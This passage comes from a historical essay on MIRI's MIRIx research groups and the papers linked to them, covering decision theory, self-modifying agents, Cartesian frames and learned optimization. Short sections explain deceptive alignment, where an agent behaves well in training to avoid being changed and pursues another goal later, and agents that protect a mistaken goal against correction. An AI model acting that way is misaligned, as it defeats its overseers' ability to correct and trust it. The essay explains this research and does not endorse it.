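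Neither founder confirms that the Los Angeles meetings shaped the guide's advice, though it is a reasonable guess. Garrabrant doesn't mention the guide in his history. The reply about the program's name, probably written by Demski, doesn't address the question, and neither does the guide. The group's success came before the guide, so it can't be evidence that the guide's advice works.

It is also unclear when the group last met. Its second meeting was scheduled for 14 June 2014, and Garrabrant says it worked on the Benford test from late that summer until about March 2015. The October 2015 paper is the last dated work that clearly came out of its meetings. Garrabrant, one of the group's founders, joined MIRI full time two months later, but the group could have continued without him because Demski was still at USC for at least another year. MIRI did not name Los Angeles among the groups increasing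 their activity in March 2019, but it kept the group on the program's page even after closing MIRIx in 2024.

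## Canberra and Oxford: groups beside a university department

The Los Angeles founders got expert criticism and paid time only after they got to know MIRI. In Canberra, several MIRIx workshop participants already had both because they worked at the Australian National University (ANU). Two ANU papers published years before the guide credit such workshops.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter say that their work on *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) "started at a MIRIxCanberra workshop" sponsored by MIRI. They thank Mayank Daswani and Daniel Filan for help in the early stages, and Nate Soares of MIRI for feedback. Everitt, Filan and colleagues write that *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) "grew out of a MIRIx workshop". They don't name the city, but all four were at ANU, so it was almost certainly Canberra. They also thank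 two other participants, David Johnston and Samuel Rathmanner. Neither paper gives a workshop date or explains how much of the work happened there.

### When a choice is also evidence

An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, so its choices can also reveal facts about it. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, looking at cat pictures may be a way to put off work and also evidence that the air in the room is bad.

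Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should use this evidence when it decides. Suppose the result depends on the agent's act *a* and a hidden fact *s*, which the act does not cause. Evidential and causal decision theory both multiply the value of each possible result by a probability and add up the products. Evidential decision theory uses *P(s | a)*, the probability of the hidden fact given the act, while causal decision theory uses *P(s)*, its probability before the agent takes the act into account.

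Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, separates the two. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent starts out thinking the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty.

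| | Take the opaque box only | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential theory | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 |
| Causal theory | 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 | 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,001,000 = $501,000 |

Evidential theory recommends taking only one box, because doing so is strong evidence that the box is full. Causal theory recommends taking both, because the money is already in place and the second box always adds $1,000. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of 931 respondents in which 31.4% favored taking both boxes and 21.3% favored taking one.

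With these sums, evidential theory recommends one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance. Everitt and colleagues argue that such problems are therefore fairly common, for example when employers try to predict whether an employee is trustworthy. Someone with an AI system's source code could predict its behavior much better than that.

Evidential agents end up richer in Newcomb's problem, but they do worse in a problem where a parasite makes agents fond of cats and also makes them ill. Half of all agents have the parasite. Illness has a value of −10, and petting a kitten has a value of 1. Infected agents pet kittens 80% of the time, and healthy ones 20% of the time. Under evidential theory, the expected value is −7 for petting and −2 for refusing, so an evidential agent refuses. Under causal theory, the values are −4 and −5, so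 a causal agent pets the kitten. Petting can't infect anyone, so the evidential agent gives up the pleasure without lowering its risk of illness.

### Several decisions in a row

Earlier work on these theories had concentrated on single choices. Everitt and colleagues studied agents that act, observe the result and act again. They found that evidential theory then has two versions, because an agent can treat as evidence either only its next act or its whole policy, meaning what it would do in every situation it might meet. They describe this as the difference between "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am".

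To show that the difference matters, they add a doctor, who removes the parasite for a fee worth 4. Among agents that stay away from the doctor, a healthy one always meets a kitten, while an infected one meets a kitten only 20% of the time and otherwise just falls ill. Both kinds of evidential agent would refuse to pet the kitten.

An agent that considers only its next act learns nothing about its health from staying away from the doctor. It expects to fall ill without meeting a kitten with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. With probability 0.6 it will meet one and refuse to pet it, after which its chance of being infected is 1 in 21. The expected value of staying away is therefore 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3. Seeing the doctor has a value of −4, so the agent goes.

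An agent that considers its whole policy treats its refusal to pet kittens as evidence before it has met any. This lowers the probability of falling ill without meeting a kitten from 40% to 10/31, or about 32%. Staying away from the doctor is now worth about −3.5, so the agent doesn't go. But half of all agents are infected whatever they plan to do about kittens. If the policy doesn't change who is infected, an agent that stays away and refuses to pet loses 5 on average, which is more than the doctor's fee.

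Causal theory doesn't split in this way. Under it, an agent predicts what would happen if something outside the agent fixed its act, and an act fixed from outside provides no evidence about the agent. So fixing the whole policy gives the same prediction about the next observation as fixing only the next act, as Everitt and colleagues prove.

They also tried two longer versions of Newcomb's problem. In one, before the prediction, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. In the other, it can look inside the opaque box before choosing.

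| Problem | Evidential, next act | Evidential, whole policy | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | Refuses it, takes one box | Refuses it, takes one box | Signs it, takes one box |
| Newcomb with a chance to look | Doesn't look, takes one box | Doesn't look, takes one box | Doesn't mind looking, takes both |
| Kitten | Refuses to pet | Refuses to pet | Pets |
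| Kitten and doctor | Sees the doctor | Stays away | Sees the doctor |

The contract leaves a causal agent with $700,000, because it makes taking one box the better choice and the predictor knows this. An evidential agent would have taken one box anyway, so it has no reason to pay for the contract. It also avoids looking in the box, even though looking is free, because once it had seen the contents, its choice would no longer be evidence about them and it would take both boxes.

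Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much the agent ends up with. Neither theory wins every time, so they conclude that neither is the final answer, and they call their paper "a first stab". Another weakness is that their causal agent's choices depend on which uncertainties the modeler treats as hidden facts and which as later chance events, and nobody had a general rule for this. Their agents also don't fully include themselves in their models of the world. If an agent plays against a copy of its own program, the copy will make the same choice, but the paper's cause-and-effect diagrams leave out this connection because it is logical, not causal.

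The paper still did something like what MIRI later called deconfusion. Someone who thinks only about single choices has no reason to ask whether evidence should come from an act or a policy. The doctor example shows that an agent must settle that question before it can follow evidential theory over time.

### Changing one's own goal

The 2016 paper is about an agent that can rewrite itself. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that intelligent agents will protect their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self still pursues it. Everitt and colleagues worked out when his claim is true.

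In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives every situation the highest possible score, 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it judges the future.

As an illustration, suppose the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 per move if it keeps trying to win, and 0.1 if it stops trying. Each later move counts 90% as much as the one before. A constant reward of 0.5 is then worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.

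| Type of agent | How it judges the future | Keep the goal | Replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will act as it does now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for how its changed self will act | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal and stops caring about chess. The ignorant agent sees no difference, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for a realistic agent makes only harmless changes. Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 that at least one optimal policy makes no changes. The newer result is more useful for safety because designers want to know that no optimal policy makes harmful changes.

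The theorem assumes the agent knows what its changes will do. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report a win. The most serious limitation is that a realistic agent protects a bad goal as firmly as a good one, so the agent will resist correction if the designers made a mistake. Maya, Tom and Ines ran into a form of this problem with their off switch.

### The workshop at Oxford

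The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at the University of Oxford, also hosted a MIRIx workshop. According to a short FHI news item, the workshop was meant to develop the technical agenda for AI safety, and participants proposed research ideas and commented on topics already in the agenda. The item is undated. The workshop probably took place in 2014 or 2015, but this is a guess based on MIRI having published its own technical agenda in 2014, the year MIRIx began.

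FHI names eight participants. Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead worked at FHI, and Katja Grace came from MIRI. The others were Paul Christiano of Berkeley, Daniel Dewey of the Oxford Martin School, Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Mark Gubrud of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Most of them already studied AI risk or related subjects professionally. The workshop shared its name with the Los Angeles meetings but was closer to a meeting between two institutes, so it is not evidence of what beginners can do.

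Oxford later had a MIRIx group too. The final version of MIRI's page for the program lists Vladimir Mikulik as the group's contact. Only the city and the name connect the group with the earlier workshop, and it left no clear public record of its meetings. It is interesting mainly because Mikulik co-wrote, with four others, a very influential paper on AI alignment.

### The learned-optimization paper

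That paper is Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training a neural network means searching for settings of the network that score well. Hubinger and colleagues consider what happens if the resulting network also performs a search, for instance by comparing plans. They call such a network a "mesa-optimizer", using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

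The network's goal may then differ from the one its designers trained it on. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and it would score equally well in training either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to reach red things might navigate skillfully to the wrong object. Making the network's goal match the training goal is called "inner alignment", and making the training goal match what people want is called "outer alignment".

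A worse possibility is "deceptive alignment". An agent that wants red things might work out that training will change it if it doesn't go to the doors. It would then go to the doors during training, so the designers would see good behavior, and pursue red things afterwards.

Filan, who had worked on the Canberra papers, questioned Evan Hubinger about this on his podcast, pointing out that training mostly selects for behavior, so it might be easier to define an optimizer by how it behaves (Filan 2021). Hubinger answered that two networks can behave identically in training and differently later, so one has to ask what is going on inside them. This is a good reason to study their internals, but it doesn't establish that search is the right thing to look for. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a network to pursue a coherent goal.

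### Did the Oxford group help write it?

The paper lists Mikulik among its first four authors, who contributed equally and appear in alphabetical order. The fifth is Scott Garrabrant, who had co-founded the Los Angeles group. The available evidence suggests that MIRIx did not produce the paper.

Hubinger described how the paper came about in the Future of Life Institute interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*. He attended MIRI's summer fellows program while he was there for a programming internship. People were discussing "optimization daemons", an older name for much the same problem, and he and some others at the program looked into it further and wrote the paper. The paper acknowledges MIRI's support and thanks 13 people by name, but no MIRIx group.

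The dates fit his account. Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of software projects, lists the paper's online repository as created on 12 February 2019, so the summer program must have taken place in 2018 or earlier. MIRI announced the guide on 9 March, 25 days after the repository appeared, so the guide didn't start the project either.

The Oxford group could still have helped. Mikulik may have discussed drafts there, and authors sometimes forget to thank a discussion group. He may also have become the group's contact only after the summer program. The published documents don't show which happened. Both Canberra papers acknowledge a MIRIx workshop. Until someone involved similarly acknowledges the Oxford group, the credit belongs to the summer program and the five authors.

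Canberra has a clearer connection with the paper, though an indirect one. The first entry in Hubinger and colleagues' bibliography is *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, a 2018 piece by Filan. They use his example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do it. They also build on a 2018 paper by Jan Leike, Tom Everitt and four others, which describes the gap between the reward that designers specify and the goal a system appears to pursue. The inner alignment problem is one source of this gap. These ideas came from former Canberra collaborators, but not necessarily from the Canberra workshops.

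### What the university provided

The guide leaves groups to find their own experienced critics, paid time and route to publication. The Canberra authors had all three. Marcus Hutter, a co-author of both papers, was an ANU professor who had spent years on the mathematics of agents that learn by acting, and he supervised doctoral students including Everitt and Leike. An Australian Research Council grant partly funded the 2015 paper, which Springer published. A shorter version of the 2016 paper went to a conference on artificial general intelligence.

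An amateur group would find a department's ordinary habits just as hard to reproduce. Three people outside the author list read drafts of the 2016 paper and suggested changes. For the 2015 paper, Leike and his coauthors programmed their decision theories and checked the examples by computer, and Leike put the code on his website. A group of friends could do all of this, but they would have to arrange it themselves, whereas at ANU it was part of the job.

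This makes it harder to say what MIRIx added. Hutter's students would have written papers without it, though they might not have written these ones. The 2015 paper cites four MIRI technical reports, including one on the kind of decision theory an embedded agent needs. MIRI had posed the question, and the ANU researchers already had a mathematical framework for studying it. The workshop brought the two together at very little cost to MIRI. That is a real contribution, but it depended on people nearby who could continue the work.

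The Canberra researchers also worked differently from the beginners MIRI wrote the guide for. They extended two theories from philosophy within an established framework, as a supervisor might recommend, rather than starting from scratch. Their results support the case for building on existing work, at least for people who have already learned it.

Several of these people went on to work on AI safety full time. Leike went to OpenAI, where he co-led a team for aligning systems much more capable than people. Filan interviewed him about it in 2023, according to a podcast listing on Winamp. Filan was still interviewing safety researchers in June 2025, when he spoke to Owain Evans about language models that generalize badly from flawed training data (Filan, 2025). Hubinger joined MIRI as a research fellow, and by December 2024 he was leading the alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, according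 to *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Filan, 2024).

Their careers are little evidence of MIRIx's own effect, because Leike and Everitt were doctoral students in a closely related field and Hubinger came through MIRI's internship and summer program. There is no sign that the Canberra group followed MIRI's recommendation to have younger students ready to take over. In March 2019, MIRI did not mention the group among those increasing their activity, and the program's page still listed Everitt as the group's contact after MIRIx closed.

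## Irvine, Seattle and Vancouver: the groups named in 2019

The work from Los Angeles, Canberra and Oxford began too early to test the guide's advice. The three groups MIRI named in its March 2019 announcement come closest to a test, because they could have used the guide almost from their next meeting. Daniel Herrmann, whose name MIRI misspelled as "Hermann", was starting a group at the University of California, Irvine. Pasha Kamyshev was the contact for a small Seattle group that was restarting, and Andrew McKnight and Evan Gaensbauer wanted more people to come to events in Vancouver.

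### Irvine and Cartesian frames

Two and a half years later, *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented a mathematical way to describe what an agent can do. Garrabrant was at MIRI, and Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild were in Irvine's Department of Logic and Philosophy of Science.

Decision theorists usually start with a list of acts and try to find the best one, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues study the acts themselves. A Cartesian frame consists of a set *A* of acts the agent can choose, a set *E* of states the environment can be in, and a table that gives the resulting world for each pair. They write the world that results from act *a* and state *e* as *a · e*.

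For example, someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take an umbrella | Dry | Dry |
| Leave it at home | Wet | Dry |

An agent can ensure a result if at least one row contains only that result. This person can ensure that they stay dry by taking the umbrella, but they can't ensure that they get wet, because leaving the umbrella at home only works if it rains. If we swap the rows and columns, the weather takes the agent's place. Sun ensures that the person stays dry, but rain doesn't ensure that they get wet, because they might have taken the umbrella.

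The frames are "Cartesian" because each one separates the agent from its environment, as the screen separates Alexei from his video game. An embedded agent has no such clean boundary. But the same world can have many frames, each with the boundary in a different place, and most of the mathematics describes how frames relate to one another.

### Fewer options, less detail

One way to change a frame is to remove some of the agent's options. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver who can take a seaside road or a highway and then discovers a country road. The numbers measure how much she likes each outcome.

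| Route | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With all three roads, she can ensure an outcome worth at least 6. If she commits to avoiding the country road, she can ensure only 5. Garrabrant and colleagues call the driver with two roads an "additive subagent" of the driver with three, because adding an option to the two-road driver gives the three-road driver.

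They compare frames using a "morphism", a pair of functions. One function, *g*, matches each act in the first frame with an act in the second. The other, *h*, runs backward, matching each state of the second environment with a state of the first. Doing *a* in state *h(f)* must give the same world as doing *g(a)* in state *f*. In the driver's case, *g* matches each road with itself, and *h* matches each kind of weather with itself.

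The second agent can therefore ensure anything the first can. If *a* leads to a good outcome in every state of the first environment, it does so in every state *h(f)*, and *g(a)* leads to those same outcomes in the second environment.

Another way to change a frame is to describe the world in less detail. Suppose an agent may ask for chocolate or not, and the environment has four possible states: only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. A detailed table records which snack the agent gets. If the table instead records only how much the agent enjoys the snack, with 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate, columns that differ only in the fruit become identical. This leaves two columns, one with chocolate available and one without.

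This bears on what the statistician Leonard Savage called the problem of small worlds. People make decisions using simplified descriptions, and the best act in a simplified description might not be best in a fuller one. For example, taking an umbrella looks like the better choice in a table that records only wet and dry weather, but perhaps not in one that also records whether the owner leaves it on the train. Cartesian frames give an exact way to move between the two tables, though they don't solve Savage's problem.

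### Teams and their members

The framework can also describe how people act together. Suppose a safe opens only if Maya and Tom both turn their keys.

| | Tom turns his key | Tom doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Maya turns hers | Open | Shut |
| Maya doesn't | Shut | Shut |

As a team, Maya and Tom have four options and can ensure either that the safe opens or that it stays shut. For Maya alone, Tom's choice is part of the environment. She can ensure that the safe stays shut but not that it opens. Garrabrant and colleagues call her a "multiplicative subagent" of the team because each of the team's options combines one of hers with one of his.

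Their first theorem is that any subagent can be reached from the larger agent in two steps, the first additive and the second multiplicative, though either step may change nothing. For example, a company might first rule out some of its options, and the sales department might then treat everyone else in the company as part of its environment. A subagent of a subagent is also a subagent of the larger agent, so if an assistant is a subagent of the sales department, the assistant is a subagent of the company too.

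The intended readers are philosophers, who ask, among other things, whether rational people can form an irrational group, or irrational people a rational one. Garrabrant and colleagues note that some earlier work counted a group as rational if all its members succeeded, but gave the group no acts of its own. In a Cartesian frame, a group has acts, so the same standard of rationality can apply to the group and to each member.

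They also ask how much a group depends on having members who share its values, and which members matter most. In the example of the safe, opening it takes both keys, so either person can keep it shut but neither can open it alone. If one key were enough, either person could open it, and neither could keep it shut alone.

### What the framework leaves out

Garrabrant and colleagues say they still need to work out how probabilities fit into the framework. This is a serious gap for decision theory. They use Newcomb's problem to introduce their tables, but the tables have no place for the probabilities on which evidential and causal decision theory differ.

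The treatment of commitment is also narrow. Removing a row leaves the columns unchanged, so this kind of commitment never lets an agent ensure more than before. But commitments are often useful because others react to them. The contract in the Canberra paper was worth signing because the predictor knew about it. A Cartesian frame can represent this only if signing is one of the acts and the table includes the predictor's response.

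A more basic difficulty for embedded agency is that a frame needs an outcome for every combination of act and state, including some that may be impossible. If part of the environment is an accurate prediction that the agent will print 1, the agent can't print 0. One could draw the boundary elsewhere and treat the prediction as part of the outcome, but someone has to choose the boundary before using the mathematics to work out what follows from it.

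### Did the Irvine group produce the paper?

Herrmann was starting a MIRIx group in 2019 and later wrote a paper with a MIRI researcher and a colleague from his own department. MIRI supported the research. The paper's acknowledgements include Abram Demski, who had posted the guide, for discussion and comments. MIRIx might have led to this sort of collaboration.

But the three could have come together in other ways. Herrmann must already have been in touch with MIRI when it announced his group, so that contact may have predated the group. He and Lopez-Wild could have met in their department. Even if a local group did bring the three together, it didn't necessarily help invent Cartesian frames. Garrabrant had developed the framework himself and published the full version on the AI Alignment Forum in 2020, and the 2021 paper presents part of it to philosophers.

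Herrmann and his coauthors also thank Irvine's Formal Social Epistemology research group for a useful discussion, but they don't thank a MIRIx group. That is only weak evidence against a MIRIx connection, since people don't thank every group they belong to and the two groups could have had members in common. The evidence for a connection is much stronger for the Canberra papers, which both mention a MIRIx workshop.

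Herrmann's relationship with MIRI probably helped bring about the paper, but there is little evidence that MIRIxIrvine's meetings did. The announcement shows that he was starting the group, but not that it met regularly or used the guide. MIRI does not list Irvine on the final version of the program's page. The group may have ended before MIRI last updated the list, or MIRI may never have added it.

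### Seattle

MIRI said in 2019 that the Seattle group was restarting, but not why it had stopped. A possible reason is that members of Seattle's rationality community were moving to Berkeley. This community was part of a wider network of people interested in reasoning and often in AI risk, many of whom met through LessWrong. Gaensbauer (2018), in *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us*, says that Seattle's community lost at least six members to Berkeley in less than two years, including some organizers, and that its reading groups stopped meeting regularly for over a year.

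The community then effectively merged with local supporters of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good. By 2018 the community was thriving again, although people were still leaving for Berkeley. This account is second-hand, since Gaensbauer lived in Vancouver and invited people in Seattle to correct him, and it concerns a much larger community than MIRIxSeattle. But a group of the size MIRI recommends, with five to nine people at its first large meeting, would have found it very hard to survive losing six.

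Kamyshev was still the group's contact on MIRI's page when the program closed in 2024. Four web searches for the group and its organizer by name found no meeting notices, papers or later accounts of it. However, the search engine matched names poorly, and a small group can run by email for years without leaving anything online. The last dated evidence of its activity is MIRI's statement that it was restarting, so it is unclear whether it ever met again.

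Seattle later had an alignment group, though nothing on its page on the events website Meetup connects it with MIRIxSeattle. The page advertises two-hour sessions at an Amazon building, with half an hour for introductions and networking followed by an hour to read and discuss a paper, typically from a 2024 list. This plan differs from MIRI's recommendation that fewer than half of a group's meetings center on existing material.

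### Vancouver

The city's rationality community described itself on its LessWrong page as "aspiring to launch a MIRIx workshop". It usually held a couple of meetups a month, including lightning talks, debates, parties and game nights. It also planned reading groups for the blog Slate Star Codex and for a book of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays.

The page has no date. If the members wrote it before March 2019, they may have carried out the plan it describes by the time of MIRI's announcement. If they wrote it later, the "events" MIRI advertised may not yet have included a workshop. Either way, the MIRIx group had to compete with many other activities for the same people's evenings.

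Gaensbauer's 2018 essay describes the wider community's recent recovery from a slump. Several members had come home excited from Center for Applied Rationality workshops in Berkeley. They then became discouraged, because many felt they could find what they wanted only in Berkeley, and it was hard for Canadians to move there. By 2018 they were focusing on their own community, which Gaensbauer thought was flourishing more than ever.

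One reader disagreed with part of his explanation, writing that people in Berkeley had the same slump after these workshops because they formed intense social connections over a weekend and then suddenly lost them. Another reader thought this happens after any sufficiently good workshop or summer camp. If they were right, a single exciting MIRIx workshop would not have been enough for Vancouver, and the guide's advice to agree on a regular schedule would have been more useful.

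Six web searches found no notice of a MIRIxVancouver meeting and no work from one. None of the 20 post titles on Gaensbauer's LessWrong page from May 2019 to February 2025 mentions MIRIx, though one announces a winter solstice meetup in Vancouver in December 2021. In *Changes in Community Dynamics* (July 2022), Gaensbauer wrote that he had not organized a rationality group "for a few years now".

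He may not have counted a MIRIx group as a rationality group, so this doesn't establish when MIRIxVancouver stopped. But it does show that MIRI's final list, which still named him as the contact two years later, is weak evidence that the group was still active. McKnight was no longer on that list. *All of Andrew McKnight's Comments + Replies* shows that someone of that name has since asked about Anthropic's work on inner alignment on the AI Alignment Forum. If this is the same person, he remained interested in the subject, but his comment is not about the group.

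By 2022 Gaensbauer had also become worried that effective altruism groups would lose successful local organizers faster than they could replace them, because large organizations in the San Francisco Bay Area and other hubs were increasingly likely to hire them. No one has shown that this happened to the Vancouver group.

### What three groups can show

MIRI named these groups because they had recently been "ramping up their activity", so they aren't a fair sample. Their activity began rising before MIRI published the guide, so any success soon afterward might only have continued that trend. But groups chosen at an unusually active time also tend to look less active later, even if the advice they receive is good.

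There was also no comparison group, because MIRI published the guide for everyone at once. A comparison of these three groups with the early Los Angeles group would mainly reflect differences in their members and their access to MIRI's researchers. The 2019 groups may also have received less attention than earlier ones, since MIRI lists the MIRIx program under 2013–2018 in its timeline, although the program stayed open until 2024. A year after the announcement, the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted in-person meetings in all three cities.

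Three groups would be too few even without these problems. Suppose one group in five would publish something without the guide and one in two would with it, which would be a very large effect. The table shows how likely each result would be if the groups succeed or fail independently.

| Groups that publish | Chance if the guide has no effect | Chance if the guide helps |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 51.2% | 12.5% |
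| Exactly one | 38.4% | 37.5% |
| Two or three | 10.4% | 50.0% |

If *Cartesian Frames* counts as the one success, the result is almost equally likely whether or not the guide has an effect. If it doesn't count, and the other two groups really published nothing, the result is about four times as likely assuming the guide has no effect. The conclusion therefore depends on a paper that doesn't mention the group, and on two groups whose later work, if any, may never have appeared online.

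Publication is also a poor measure of what MIRI was asking people to do, because a group could help its members understand a problem, or help one of them decide to leave the field, without writing a paper. MIRI reimbursed the groups' expenses, so its accounts might show when they met. Comparing every group's expense claims from before and after March 2019 could show whether the three groups kept meeting and whether others lasted longer, but it would not isolate the guide's effect.

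## The other groups, and readers outside the program

At least 17 groups used the MIRIx name. MIRI lists 15 on the program's page, and the table below adds Irvine and Waterloo. A dated trace is an announcement, report or paper that shows a group meeting, planning to meet or producing something. MIRI's page doesn't count because it gives only cities and contacts.

| Group | Contact or organizer | First dated trace | Last dated trace | Known output |
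|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Alex Mennen | April 2014, workshop | October 2015, paper | The Benford test paper, and part of the work behind logical induction |
| Tel Aviv | Joshua Fox, Vanessa Kosoy | July 2014, workshop notice | The same notice | Not established |
| Seattle | Pasha Kamyshev | August 2014, workshop | March 2019, restart | Teaching notes on logic, and a write-up of a failed theorem |
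| Vancouver | Evan Gaensbauer | September 2014, workshop plan | March 2019, call for members | None found |
| Waterloo | Sam Eisenstat | 7 February 2015, workshop | 14 February 2015, plan for another | A workshop report with a conjecture |
| Canberra | Tom Everitt | 2015, paper | 2016, paper | Two papers |
| Zurich | Marko Thiel | April 2017, workshop notice | The same notice | Not established |
| Irvine | Daniel Herrmann | March 2019, new group | The same announcement | None confirmed, though Herrmann co-wrote *Cartesian Frames* |
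| Oxford | Vladimir Mikulik | Undated workshop at FHI | Not established | None confirmed |
| Zagreb | Mislav Jurić, Mario Brčić | Not established | Not established | None confirmed, though both contacts co-wrote a survey in 2020 |
| Kagoshima | Richard Möhn | None found | None found | None found |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts | James Babcock | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Cambridge, UK | John Aspden | Not established | Not established | Not established |
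| Columbus | Corey Staten, Danielle Lanz | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Fort Collins | Steve Kommrusch | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Prague | Tomáš Gavenčiak | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Stockholm | Erik Engelhardt | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Eight groups left dated traces, none later than March 2019, when the guide was published. The groups may have kept meeting after that. Several early groups made their plans on public mailing lists or LessWrong's meetup pages, and a group that moved to private messages could have continued without leaving public traces.

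### Tips before the guide

In *MIRIxVancouver workshop*, a mailing list post, Evan (2014; almost certainly Evan Gaensbauer) asked who would come to a workshop that he and Andrew McKnight hoped to host that October. McKnight proposed a weekend, but one interested person replied that it was the only one that month he couldn't manage. There is no sign that the workshop took place. In November McKnight invited up to about ten people to an afternoon that he called "a bit smaller than a MIRIx", and asked them to get the details from him privately or on Facebook.

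McKnight also passed on advice from Patrick LaVictoire, who joined MIRI soon afterwards. LaVictoire recommended gathering at least four people for a weekend afternoon, brainstorming topics, forming working groups and taking frequent breaks. He also suggested providing whiteboards and snacks, and finishing with a silly ritual. In general, he advised groups to work on topics that interested them and to start with material as basic as they needed.

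Apart from the ritual, nearly all of this is in the guide, so some groups had a short version of its advice more than four years before it was published. This makes it harder to compare groups from before and after March 2019. But LaVictoire wanted at least four people from the beginning, whereas the guide recommends starting with one or two others. MIRI does not explain the change, though Vancouver's trouble finding a weekend illustrates one reason for it.

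### Waterloo: four people and three papers

On 7 February 2015, four people met for a MIRIx workshop at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Eisenstat (2015) wrote it up the same night in *MIRIxUW workshop report*. He had picked three texts on logical uncertainty, by Benja Fallenstein, Paul Christiano and Abram Demski. The group spent most of its time reading Christiano's text and discussing whatever they found interesting or confusing.

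One thing they worked out was why Christiano's rule for changing probabilities uses a quantity called Bregman divergence. This measures how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*. Draw a curve *F* that bends upward, draw its tangent at *q*, and measure the gap between the curve and the tangent at *p*:

*D(p, q) = F(p) − F(q) − F′(q)(p − q)*

If *F(p) = p²*, the gap is *(p − q)²*, the ordinary squared distance. Other curves define nearness differently. The failed repair from the first Los Angeles workshop shows why the choice matters, though nobody at Waterloo is recorded as using this example. In that repair, squared distance turned probabilities of 1, 1 and 0 into 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3. With *F(p) = p* ln *p*, the nearest numbers that add up to 1 keep the original proportions, so they are 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

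The drawback of this fix is that a statement that starts at 0 stays there, even if it later turns out to be true. Logicians call a prior, the set of probabilities a reasoner starts with, dogmatic if it assigns certainty to something that logic leaves open. Eisenstat showed the others why priors closely related to Fallenstein's are dogmatic, and conjectured that Fallenstein's own prior was too. Another participant, Tobias, noticed that one of Christiano's definitions was related to quantum logic. He also persuaded Eisenstat that type theory, which MIRI later recommended to receivers, might help with logical uncertainty.

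The reading also showed the group what it needed to learn. Christiano's paper draws on five fields, including computability theory and information theory. Eisenstat thought the most important was first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some", because all the others depended on it. He suggested that the group help people learn it and offered to lecture.

A week later, in *Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop*, Eisenstat (2015) proposed discussing the same three texts again and asking which desirable properties each prior had. Nate Soares and Fallenstein had just published a list of eight such properties. Eisenstat recommended four textbook chapters, each about ten pages long, to anyone new to logic, and set aside time at the start for difficulties. He wasn't sure whether this was too fast or too slow, and asked for feedback.

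The Seattle group had dealt with the same problem in advance. At its workshop in August 2014, Quinn Maurmann gave tutorials on logic, up to Löb's theorem, and the participants solved problems in between. They turned to a paper on probabilistic logic only in the second half of Sunday. One participant, John Salvatier, described Maurmann's written notes and problems as "basically critical". Maurmann left with an idea for a new version of Löb's theorem and took a week or two to find out why it didn't quite work. He posted a link to his write-up on LessWrong, where nobody discussed it.

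Neither workshop kept to the limit on reading that the guide later set, but in both, questions raised by the reading led to a new mathematical claim. But the claims came from Eisenstat and Maurmann, who already knew enough logic to teach the others. The surviving accounts contain much less about what the beginners learned.

### From Waterloo to MIRI

In May 2015, three months after the Waterloo workshop, Eisenstat, who was by then working at Twitter, attended MIRI's workshop on decision theory. Three of the five participants MIRI lists from outside its staff had been involved in MIRIx groups: Eisenstat, and Scott Garrabrant and Evan Lloyd from Los Angeles. At the end of the month, Maurmann and Vanessa Kosoy attended a workshop on logical uncertainty. MIRIx was supposed to find people to invite to these workshops, and that month it seems to have been doing so.

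Eisenstat went to two more workshops in 2016, when he was at the University of California, Berkeley, and to another in March 2017, when he was at Google. MIRI (2017) announced on 31 March that it had hired him as a research fellow. The announcement does not mention the Waterloo group, but it does mention his research in mathematical logic at Waterloo and three pieces of work he had already done with MIRI, on decision theory and on agents that reason about themselves.

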